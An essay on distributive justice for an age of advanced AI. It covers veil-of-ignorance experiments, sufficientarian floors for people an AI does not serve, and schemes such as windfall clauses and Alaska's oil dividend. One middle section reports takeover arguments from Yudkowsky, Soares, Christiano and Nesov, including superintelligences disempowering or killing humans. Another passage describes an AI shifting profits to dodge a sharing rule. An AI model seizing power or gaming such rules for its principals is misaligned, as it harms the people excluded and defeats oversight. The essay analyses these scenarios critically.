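Rawls was thinking of choices that would shape people's whole lives, and experiments that pay a few dollars reproduce such choices poorly. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, tried to raise the stakes by making a low payment harm a person's later prospects. Each participant chose how to divide money between two players without knowing which of the two they would be. The most efficient division gave one player 240 units and the other nothing. Every 20 units taken from the first player gave the second only 10, so an equal split left them with 80 each.

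The participants then earned more money by moving sliders on a screen to an exact position. In one version, anyone who had received less than 75 units had to do this without a numerical scale, which made it much harder. Most participants in that version chose the equal split, compared with only 13.7% in an earlier experiment with the same divisions but no second task. When losing the scale mattered less, more than a third still chose the equal split.

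Teng and colleagues count this as support for the difference principle, but it supports a high floor equally well. The equal split was the only division that gave both players at least 75 units, so someone who cared only about getting everyone to 75 would also have chosen it. The equal split also paid more on average for anyone who could place at least three more sliders with the scale than without it.

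People seem to protect the worst-off more when dividing harm. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, participants divided harm between one person and a group, and usually accepted more total harm to avoid placing a disproportionate amount on one person.

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents. Like people, the agents preferred the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, and they agreed on it more often. Their choices varied with the underlying model and the language of their persona descriptions. An AI's preference for this principle may therefore reflect its training and instructions, and it adds little to the evidence from people.

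### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

The philosopher Iason Gabriel suggested in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that people could use the veil of ignorance to choose principles for AI. He expected concern for the worst-off to move them towards principles that favour equality or prioritise people who have less. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), through five online studies with 2,508 participants.

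Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees in separate fields, some with many trees and some with few. The other three members were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. An AI assistant could follow the principle of collecting as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the fields that already had many, or the principle of helping the members with the poorest fields. Some participants chose the principle before they knew which field they would get, and others chose afterwards.

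Most participants behind the veil told the AI to help the worst-off. In four of the five studies, the veil raised the odds of this choice by a factor of 2.2 to 9.3. It had no significant effect in the fifth, where the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words.

Concern about fairness predicted these choices much better than fear of a bad outcome did. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. *Measuring tastes for equity and aggregate wealth behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) also found that people's preferences about distribution were independent of their attitudes to risk.

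Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to gain by switching. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. But the second choice was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their principle. In *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest*, Czarnik (2006) used real payments and found that most people abandoned the standard of fairness they had endorsed behind the veil once their own money was at stake.

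These results do not contradict Frohlich and Oppenheimer's. Participants had only two options, and neither guaranteed a minimum and then maximized the total, so someone who wanted to protect the poorest and then raise the total had to choose between those aims. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such combined principles for AI.

### Whose gains the rule maximizes

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a rule that maximized the average across everyone in the group, subject to a floor. An AI that serves its principals subject to a floor keeps the floor but replaces that average with its principals' interests.

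Of the four distributions above, a group that maximizes the average with a floor of $10,000 would choose distribution 4. Under the same floor, an AI that works only for people in the high class would choose distribution 2, which gives them $30,000 instead of $26,000. People in the medium-low class would get $15,000 instead of $20,000, and the average would fall by $1,700. The lowest class would get $1,500 more, but only because the AI had just four distributions to choose from. If it could set each income separately, it would lower theirs to $10,000.

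Maximizing an average can leave people at the floor too. If a group had set its floor at $8,000, it would have got distribution 3, where the lowest class gets exactly $8,000. But unlike a non-principal, who has no chance of turning out to be the principal, everyone in the group had a chance of being in a higher class, and the average income of $23,550 would have partly compensated for the risk of being in the lowest.

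Even a person who did have that chance might reject the AI's plan. In the 100-unit example, every division that meets the floor of 5 has an average of 10, so the groups' principle gives no reason to prefer 55 units for one person and 5 for each of the other nine over an equal split. Someone behind the veil would have a one-in-ten chance of getting the 55. If their welfare were the logarithm of what they held, they would value this gamble the same as a certain 6.4 units, which is less than the 10 they would get from an equal split.

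The participants rejected a ceiling because they wanted to reward effort and preserve the incentive to work. Those reasons may not apply to AI either, since they are weaker when a machine produces the income. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, note that people's views about distribution depend heavily on what causes income differences.

The popularity of the groups' principle is therefore evidence that people want a floor, but not that they would accept a rule that maximizes someone else's gains above it. The AI design closest to the groups' principle is harm-bounded alignment with equal weights for everyone.

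### Having enough

Experiments can show what people would choose, but not whether they have a right to more than a minimum. Sufficientarians say they do not, if the minimum is enough. Harry Frankfurt argued that when we object to inequality, we are usually troubled because some people have too little. A poor family's problem is that it cannot afford what it needs, and it would have the same problem whether its neighbours were rich or poor.

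Frankfurt also thought that concern with equality does harm, because people who compare their lives with what others have may stop asking what they need themselves. For him, having enough means that a person can reasonably be content without more, not just that they can survive.

Allard and Cova's *Equality Beyond Needs-Satisfaction* describes how the philosopher Paula Casal separated two claims in this view. The positive claim is that it is especially important for people to have enough. The negative claim is that once everyone has enough, how the rest is distributed no longer matters. Someone who cares about equality can accept the positive claim, so the dispute is mostly about the negative one.

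Casal objects that sufficiency sets no standard for distribution above the line. Suppose 5 units are enough and there are 1,000 units to divide among ten people. On the negative claim, giving everyone 100 is no more just than giving one person 955 and the rest 5 each. The claim would also permit taxing people with 6 units to pay for a gift to someone with 900, as long as nobody fell below 5.

Sufficientarians can reply that such indifference is reasonable if the line is high enough. Roger Crisp imagined a choice between giving expensive wine to the super-rich and to people who are richer still. He thought we have no clear intuition that the less rich should get it. Larry Temkin disagreed, and thought the worse-off had a stronger claim even when everyone was rich.

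Robert Huseby instead used two lines. Below the lower one, people cannot meet their basic needs, and helping them takes absolute priority. Above the upper one, people are likely to be content with their lives. Between the two, people still have a claim to more, and worse-off people have the stronger claim. Huseby would therefore not be satisfied with a floor that covers only basic needs.

Liam Shields gave up the negative claim. On his account, the reasons for helping someone further become much weaker once that person has enough, but they do not disappear. That sharp drop is enough to make the line morally important. This answers Casal, but it also removes the justification for an AI that gives no weight to other people's gains above the floor. If the AI gives those gains even a very small weight, it can have reason to lift people above the floor when the total gain is large.

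An AI that gives no weight to gains above the floor acts on the negative claim. *Sufficientarianism*, by Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, analyses a formal criterion that also incorporates this claim. The criterion counts how many people have a "good enough" level of well-being, so it has the same weakness as a school's pass mark.

Allard and Cova asked people whether imaginary countries should raise their minimum wage. In one study, the minimum was always $1,000 a month, but a decent life cost $200 in some countries and $1,400 in others, and the richest quarter earned either $5,000 or $7,500 on average. Across three studies, people gave special importance to meeting needs but disagreed about whether inequality still mattered once needs were met, so public opinion does not settle the dispute. Allard and Cova also point out that people who chose a floor in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments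 could have been compromising between equality and efficiency, rather than acting on a belief that only having enough matters.

### Rawls on floors set by intuition

Rawls had a different complaint, that principles combining a floor with maximization do not determine how high the floor should be. People therefore have to rely on intuition to balance the needs of the poor against the gains of everyone else. The difference principle needs no such number because it sets the floor as high as possible. Rawls also suspected that people who keep adjusting a minimum sensibly as society changes may be following the difference principle without realizing it.

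Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, accept that their groups chose what Rawls called an "intuitionistic" principle. In their later book, Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that the groups still agreed on an amount for the floor. They add that a fair floor should depend on circumstances, since a medieval village could never have guaranteed everyone the equivalent of $10,000 a year.

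That reply shows that people can agree on a floor, but not that the floor they choose is right. The levels depended heavily on who was in the group, and in real life the people who set a floor usually know whether they will pay for it. A principal who chose the floor for an AI could also appeal to intuition, and would gain more the further the floor was below the right level.

The difference principle favors distribution 1, where everyone gets at least $13,000. That is only $2,000 more than the lowest income in distribution 4, and the average is $6,100 lower. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compared a floor to fire insurance. People insure their houses because it would be a calamity to lose one and be unable to buy another, but they do not spend everything they have to make the worst outcome slightly better. If a society can afford a comfortable minimum, a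 small loss for the poorest may bring a very large gain for others.

Rawls could answer that Hare assumes the floor already protects people from anything they could not bear. Even if it does, Hare's argument is about a gain that the person choosing might share. It does not explain why someone should accept a small loss to benefit a principal whose place they could never have had.

### A floor that really is enough

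The best defence of the AI's plan is independent of what anyone would choose behind a veil. Suppose 5 units are enough in Frankfurt's generous sense, so that each of the nine has a good home, health care, an education, free time and no fear of losing them. They cannot complain of hardship, or of theft if the principal acquired the other 55 units fairly.

People who receive only the guaranteed minimum can object only that the principal could have given them more. Nearly everyone who has more than they need could also give more to others. People go on holiday instead of sending the money to strangers who are already comfortable, and few would say this wrongs the strangers. If a person may do this, it is hard to see why an AI acting for that person may not.

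This defence works only if the floor is enough, and few existing floors are. New York's minimum for drivers is meant to match an ordinary minimum wage, and a floor made only of negative rights can leave people in poverty. A sufficientarian has the same complaint as an egalitarian when people are held at floors like these.

The defence is harder to maintain when the surplus is very large. If the total grows to 1,000,000 units, the principal gets 999,955 and the others still get 5 each. Doubling the shares of all nine others would take 45 units from the principal, less than 0.005% of the principal's share. If the principal refused, a strict sufficientarian could call the refusal mean, but not unjust. On Shields's view, even a weak reason to help might be decisive when helping takes so little from the principal.

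A surplus can also change what counts as enough. Adam Smith observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, though the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. If the principal's wealth drives up the price of housing, or employers start to expect skills that only expensive schools teach, 5 units may stop being enough even if no one loses any. *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* (Cholewa, 2024) therefore proposes a fixed threshold and a second that moves with relative fairness. A sufficientarian can accept such a floor, but an AI would have to keep raising it as its principals got richer.

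A person can also have enough and still depend on someone else's will. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this domination, and the classic example is a slave with a kind master, who may never beat the slave but is free to. If the principal can edit the AI's floor, the nine have their 5 units only while the principal allows it, and the principal would gain by lowering the floor.

A sufficientarian could answer that nobody has enough unless their position is secure. Security would then be part of the floor, and the principal could not control the floor. The nine would need a court, a vote or resources of their own to defend it. Rawls protected people from this kind of dependence separately from the difference principle. *Cultural theory and political philosophy* explains that he gave equal basic liberties priority over that principle, so a higher income could not make up for losing them.

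Having a say may also change how people respond to a floor. In some of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, participants earned money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the group's principle then determined how much of it went to those who had earned least. People who received money from the others corrected more mistakes in later rounds if their group had chosen the principle, and fewer if the experimenters had imposed the same kind of floor. The groups with an imposed floor also had no discussion, so the difference may have come from talking together rather than from choosing.

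## Proposals for dividing wealth produced by AI

If AI makes the economy thousands of times larger, a good life for everyone would take only a tiny part of it. People who control the rest might then give everyone far more than a minimum. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) takes this view in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, which mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a permanent underclass. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people who have less. So even if a few oligarchs captured everything, Alexander writes, the worst outcome for everyone else would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

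A donor who makes a pledge like Amodei's gives other people a positive weight in their own objective. The argument from abundance is stronger if it also covers principals who have made no such pledge, but its critics dispute that it applies to them.

### Whether a tiny cost is small enough

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky answers the argument that a superintelligent AI would spare Earth because doing so would take so little of its wealth. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce its income by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that is no reason to expect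 the money unless he wants to give it to you.

Trade might not help either. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both go on existing. An AI might get more from Earth's sunlight by using it directly than by leaving it to people and trading with them, just as owners had horses slaughtered once cars had replaced them.

Yudkowsky is writing about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, but the same reasoning applies to one that gives weight only to its principals, as in the division of 1,000 units.

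The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has replied that the weight is unlikely to be exactly zero. Humans care slightly about creatures too weak to threaten them, and Christiano thinks humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources on protecting what such creatures want. An AI trained on human writing and rewarded for treating people well might also care slightly about humans. Even a trillionth of its resources could be enough to give humanity a decent life. Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thinks it is unreasonable to be nearly certain that an AI would not care about them at all.

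Yudkowsky and Nate Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that slight concern helps only if it is the right kind. An AI might grant every human wish without safeguards, so that humanity died out the first time someone wished for it. It might preserve people but edit them to suit its other preferences, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. They present these as illustrations rather than predictions, and argue that most ways of caring a little about humans would not produce a life that humans would want.

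This objection is weaker when the AI serves human principals, who know roughly what a good life is. The difficulty is then getting their mild goodwill into the AI's objective, and even if it is included, a very small weight may achieve little. Suppose welfare is the logarithm of what a person holds, and the AI gives each other person's welfare a millionth of the weight it gives the principal's. Each of the others then gets a millionth of what the principal gets. If 1,000,000 units are divided among one principal and nine others, each of the nine gets about 1 unit, so a floor of 5 would still determine what they get. With a billion units, each of the nine would get about 1,000.

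In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Vladimir Nesov expects a superintelligence that cares slightly about humanity to keep people comfortable but permanently powerless. Once it has decided to keep people around, it has no reason to look after them badly, because looking after them well takes only a fraction of the resources it has set aside for them. People would lose nearly all other resources. Nesov counts about 4 billion galaxies within reach. A trillionth of that is 0.004 of a galaxy, which could still include hundreds of millions of stars. But people could never get more, and as the universe ran down, this fixed allotment would limit how long they could live and how far their minds could develop.

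One reader objected that Nesov's outcome requires the AI to value humanity within a narrow range. If it valued humanity slightly less, it would use the resources for something else, and if it valued humanity slightly more, it would share real power. Nesov also accepts that people might not survive the transition, because an AI trying to build quickly might find Earth's surface the most convenient place to start. Even if everything goes well, people in Nesov's future get a very generous minimum and nothing beyond it.

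### Principals who want only so much

Principals might also leave a surplus because they run out of things to want. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models this possibility. Forethought is a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, and its model has three types of powerholder:

- Easygoers get less and less from each additional resource. They might want a flourishing Milky Way and care little about what happens beyond it.
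- Bodhisattvas want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse, flourishing beings.
- Rivals also want as much as they can get, but for purposes that conflict with the bodhisattvas' aims, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves.

Suppose AI makes space reachable and it is then sold at auction. Easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, and the distant ones stay cheap. If there are B bodhisattvas and R rivals with equal resources, the bodhisattvas get B/(B + R) of the distant galaxies.

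The result depends heavily on how many people hold power. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. With a million powerholders, there would be about 100 of each, and the bodhisattvas would get about half of the distant resources. With 10,000 powerholders, their expected share would be 43%, because there is a 14% chance that neither type is present. With 100, their expected share would be 1%, and most likely nobody in power would care what happened to those resources.

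Even a bodhisattva might not pass the surplus on to people without power, and might prefer to create new beings who flourish more efficiently than existing people do. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on the same idea, argues that this division of resources is both likely and desirable, because modest wants mostly concern nearby resources and more exotic wants can be met with distant ones. That is reassuring for people whose modest wants count, but non-principals also need nearby resources, and easygoing principals compete for those.

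Wants can also grow. Forethought notes that people may want more resources once they have satisfied their current desires, or once technology lets them enjoy consuming enormous amounts. Yudkowsky argues that competition works against easygoing AI, because a company that built an AI content with a single solar panel would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. If that company stopped, another would build it instead.

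Powerholders who each care a little may still give nothing unless they coordinate. Forethought describes a person whose welfare is

u = x + m · y,

where x is what the person spends on private goods, y is what everyone together spends on a shared cause, and m is how much the person values a dollar spent on the cause. If m is 0.001, someone who gives a dollar alone loses $1 and gains a tenth of a cent's worth of satisfaction. If 10,000 such people each agree to give a dollar, each loses $1 and gains $10 worth. The deal benefits everyone who takes part as long as there are more than 1/m of them, which here means more than 1,000. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that the future could go much better if people manage to make such agreements. A very small group of principals might have too few members for one to be worthwhile, even if all of them were mildly kind.

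### When nobody needs people's work

Many people today get more than a minimum because someone profits from their doing well. Employers pay for skills, and governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations look after ordinary people because they bring in money or can threaten the organization's hold on power. If AI can do people's jobs better and more cheaply, they argue, the first reason will disappear, and the second could weaken.

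Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a person's training and later collects an extra $15,000 in taxes as a result. It has a financial reason to pay even if it doesn't care about the person. If a machine takes the job, the training brings in no extra taxes, and the government will pay only if it values the person's welfare or needs their support.

Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals depends less on a productive population. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, since oil fields still need some workers and eventually run dry.

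Resource wealth does not determine whether a country's people benefit from it. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers face, since a ruler who fears a revolt has a reason to buy people's support. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund.

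The evidence for the curse is also disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and concluded in 2011 that reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Poor government may explain why some countries depend on a single resource.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI suggest that this kind of pessimism may be too fatalistic. Their use of AGI (artificial general intelligence) includes robots able to do physical work. They point out that nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose work has little market value, above all the elderly. Rich people could keep such a system going by enforcing it on one another. Each pays taxes that fund the courts, and the courts punish anyone who doesn't pay.

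But the elderly are an imperfect comparison, because they vote in large numbers, most of them used to work, and nearly every taxpayer expects to join them. If AI made most people permanently unnecessary to the economy, the few who paid for everyone else would not expect to need the payments themselves. Drago and Laine accept in *The Intelligence Curse* that incentives do not decide everything and that abundance could keep people alive and comfortable. But they worry about how long any arrangement can last when the people who depend on it have no power, because greed and competition between states have no natural limit.

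This matters for floors because someone has to keep revising them, as New York's commission did for drivers. If people lose their influence, a floor may stay in the law while nobody raises it or checks that it still works. That is a reason to prefer rules that raise people's income automatically or leave them with some power.

### Fixed payments, shares and ownership

Proposals for sharing AI wealth differ in how people's income responds to growth and in how much control people have over the source of that income. To illustrate the first difference, suppose output per person is $80,000 and each person receives $20,000 under every proposal. Capital, such as businesses and machines, earns its owners 40% of output, or $32,000 per person, and yields 10% a year. Businesses' total sales are $160,000 per person, which is more than output because companies also sell to one another.

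AI then raises output per person tenfold, to $800,000, with no change in prices, and sales also grow tenfold. In the table, capital either still earns 40% of output or earns 80% because machines have replaced most workers.

| Design | Income at the start | After growth, capital earns 40% | After growth, capital earns 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 25% of output per person | $20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
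| 12.5% of business sales | $20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 62.5% of capital income | $20,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| $200,000 of capital, with all earnings spent | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| A constant 62.5% of all capital | $20,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |

When output per person grows tenfold, a fixed payment falls from 25% of it to 2.5%. Linking the payment to consumer prices would protect what it can buy but would not raise it here, since prices haven't changed. Linking it to output makes it a share of output, so people's income grows with the economy, as it did when the nine had a positive weight in the division of 100 units.

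Ownership can work like either a fixed payment or a share, so a single grant of capital doesn't guarantee a share of growth. Someone who receives $200,000 of capital and spends the earnings will still have $200,000 of capital after the economy has grown, unless the assets become more valuable or more profitable. If growth comes mainly from rich people reinvesting their profits in new machines, everyone else's fraction of the total shrinks. To stay at 62.5%, they would have to reinvest too, or the government would have to keep giving them new shares.

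Under a law passed in 2025, the United States government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible child born between 2025 and 2028. At a 10% return, that would yield $100 a year, so an income of $20,000 a year would take $200,000 in capital.

Trammell and Ho compare proposals by how much control they give people, leaving aside how much money a government raises. Universal basic income, in which the government sends everyone cash, gives the least control because citizens influence the source of the money only through their votes. Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed it. A sovereign wealth fund gives citizens somewhat more control, because the state owns shares in companies and can collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital goes further by giving the shares to individuals, who can vote as shareholders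 and receive dividends directly.

In an extreme case, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen a device that could shut down or even destroy some valuable equipment. Like a strike today, this would let people stop production if the owners broke their promises. It would also give them bargaining power, like a seller who can refuse a deal. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea sounds cartoonish and could be extremely dangerous, and they use it mainly to show what direct control would mean.

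Giving non-principals voting shares would make them principals, at least formally, because a company's AI is meant to serve its owners. But someone with one vote in hundreds of millions has little influence, and shareholders who want the highest return may tell the AI to treat everyone else as it did before. Ownership helps most when nearly everyone has a substantial stake.

People could use a cash income to buy capital, so it is not obvious that governments should make that choice for them. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why governments might: people used to living on wages may save too little, concentrated ownership could give the rich excessive political power, and a large fund may invest more cheaply than millions of small savers. Some schemes would stop people from selling their shares, because someone who sold them all in a bad month would lose the future income.

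### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, under which an AI company commits in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large relative to the output of the whole world. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing early, far less than it would if it were already making them.

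Suppose the clause requires a company to give away 20% of any profit above 1% of world output, and world output is $120 trillion. A company with a profit of $2 trillion would exceed the threshold by $800 billion and give away $160 billion, or about $20 for each of 8 billion people. If world output grew tenfold and the company's profit were 10% of it, the clause would provide about $2,700 per person. The clause would therefore do little for people who lost their jobs before profits became enormous, and they would still need an ordinary safety net.

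OpenAI once had a similar rule. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and anything above the limit would go to its nonprofit parent. Drago and Laine cite the company's later plan to remove the limit as a sign that promises of this kind are weak. OpenAI removed it in October 2025, and the nonprofit received a stake of about 26% instead.

The nonprofit's 26% stake gives it more than the old limits would have in moderate outcomes, but much less if AI produces most of the world's income, which is the case the limits were designed for. Suppose the limits had let investors take a total of $1 trillion. If the company eventually returned $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion under the limits, but would receive $312 billion from the stake. If the company returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the limits,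 but would receive $2.6 trillion from the stake.

Any rule based on profit also depends on how the law or contract defines profit. Suppose a company sells $100 of services, has costs of $60 and must share 25% of its $40 profit, or $10. If it paid $20 to a sister company abroad for the right to use an AI model, its reported profit would fall to $20 and the amount it had to share to $5, although the two companies' combined profit would not change. Every dollar that an AI moved outside the definition would save its principals 25 cents, so an AI good at maximizing their income would look for ways to do it. A company may also be able to postpone reporting a profit for years by reinvesting everything it earns in equipment.

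A share of sales is harder to avoid, since payments to a sister company don't reduce sales. Taking 10% of sales would raise the same $10 before and after the transfer. But a shop that made $2 on $100 of sales would owe five times its profit. Companies could also reduce their total sales by merging with their suppliers, since what one department passes to another is not a sale. Where payment depends on a threshold, companies could avoid it by splitting up. Under the windfall clause above, a company with a profit of $2 trillion could avoid paying anything by becoming two companies that each earned $1 trillion, unless the clause counted them together.

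### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has the oldest large test of a share rule. Voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save some of the state's oil royalties, and since 1982 nearly every resident has received an annual dividend from it. The fund is now worth more than $80 billion, or about $130,000 per recipient.

State law still contains a formula for the dividend. Under the *Alaska Statutes* (2018), the income available for distribution is 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five years, up to a limit that depends on the year's income and the fund's reserves. Half of this goes to dividends, which the state divides among eligible applicants after some deductions, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *About Us* page. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of the five years, 21% of the $25 billion total would be $5.25 billion, and half of that, divided among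 625,000 people, would be $4,200 each.

Basing the payment on five years of income makes it steadier than the fund's annual income. If the fund earned nothing in the last of those years and had ample reserves, the dividend would fall by 20%, to $3,360. Similarly, in 2001 the fund had just lost money for the first time, but the dividend fell by less than 10%, to $1,850.28, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Dividend Dips but Continues to Roll In*.

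The formula did not protect the dividend from politicians. Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, and when oil revenue collapsed, the state needed money for public services. The reporter James Brooks writes that lawmakers facing severe shortfalls stopped following the formula in 2016 and began choosing the amount themselves. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that they could, because the formula is not in the state constitution. That year's dividend was $1,100 instead of more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The Alaska Dispatch News (2017) calculated that the state spent about $670 million on dividends instead of $1.5 billion.

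The payment amounts since then come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* for 2018 to 2024, Fortune (2025) for 2025, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) for 2026.

| Year | Payment per person |
|---|---|
| 2017 | $1,100 |
| 2018 | $1,600 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | $992 |
| 2021 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
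| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,200 |

In nine of these ten years, the payment was lower than the $1,850 paid in 2001, even before adjusting for inflation. Alaskans would usually have received more from a fixed payment of that amount, if the state had honoured it. The payments also varied more than the formula was meant to allow, nearly tripling between 2021 and 2022 and then falling by 60%. Brooks notes that since 2020 lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

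Alaska's 2026 budget shows how the dividend competes with other state spending. *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (Smith, 2026) reports that the formula would have paid about $3,800 per person and cost nearly $2.5 billion. Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed paying that amount and drawing $1.8 billion from the state's savings. The House instead approved $1,500, along with nearly $158 million in extra money for schools. The final payment was $1,000 plus $200 in energy relief, which, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*, came from unexpected oil revenue.

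Much of the other $2,600 still went to residents' schools, health care and police, because the fund supplies more than 60% of the state's general-purpose budget. According to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska lawmakers settle on roughly $1,650 PFD, energy relief amount* (2024), the planned 2024 dividend took 25% of the annual draw on the fund, leaving 75% for other state spending. Norway also uses its fund to pay for public services.

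But Alaska raised the money by cutting the dividend, which was hard on poor people. A $2,600 cut is 13% of income for someone who makes $20,000 and 1.3% for someone who makes $200,000. An income tax could have raised the same amount while taking more from the rich. People who would have paid that tax had a reason to prefer a smaller dividend, much as a principal has a reason to prefer a lower welfare floor.

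Alaska's voters have political power but still could not keep the formula in force. A share rule for AI wealth would probably face more pressure, since far more money would be at stake and the people paying might have more influence than the people receiving it. Putting the formula in a constitution would make it harder to change. Individual accounts would offer another kind of protection, because lawmakers would have to tax or confiscate property that people already owned instead of just approving a smaller payment. But if Alaska had put its whole fund into such accounts, the state would have lost its largest source of money for services.

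### Protection in bad years

A share of output rises and falls with the economy. If output per person dropped from $80,000 to $48,000, a 25% share would fall from $20,000 to $12,000, and some people would no longer have enough. A share of profits could fall much further, because a small decline in sales can wipe out profits. For example, a company with sales of $100 and fixed costs of $90 loses its entire profit if sales fall by 10%.

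A government could combine the two designs and pay each person either $20,000 or 25% of output per person, whichever was more. After tenfold growth everyone would get $200,000, and in the bad year they would still get $20,000. But the payments in the bad year would take 42% of output instead of 25%, when taxpayers had less to spare.

A reserve would make that promise easier to keep. Covering the missing $8,000 per person would mean saving 40% of one year's payment if the recession came before AI had made the economy richer, but only 4% after tenfold growth. The guarantee is therefore hardest to fund early on, when people may already be losing their jobs but the gains from AI are still small.
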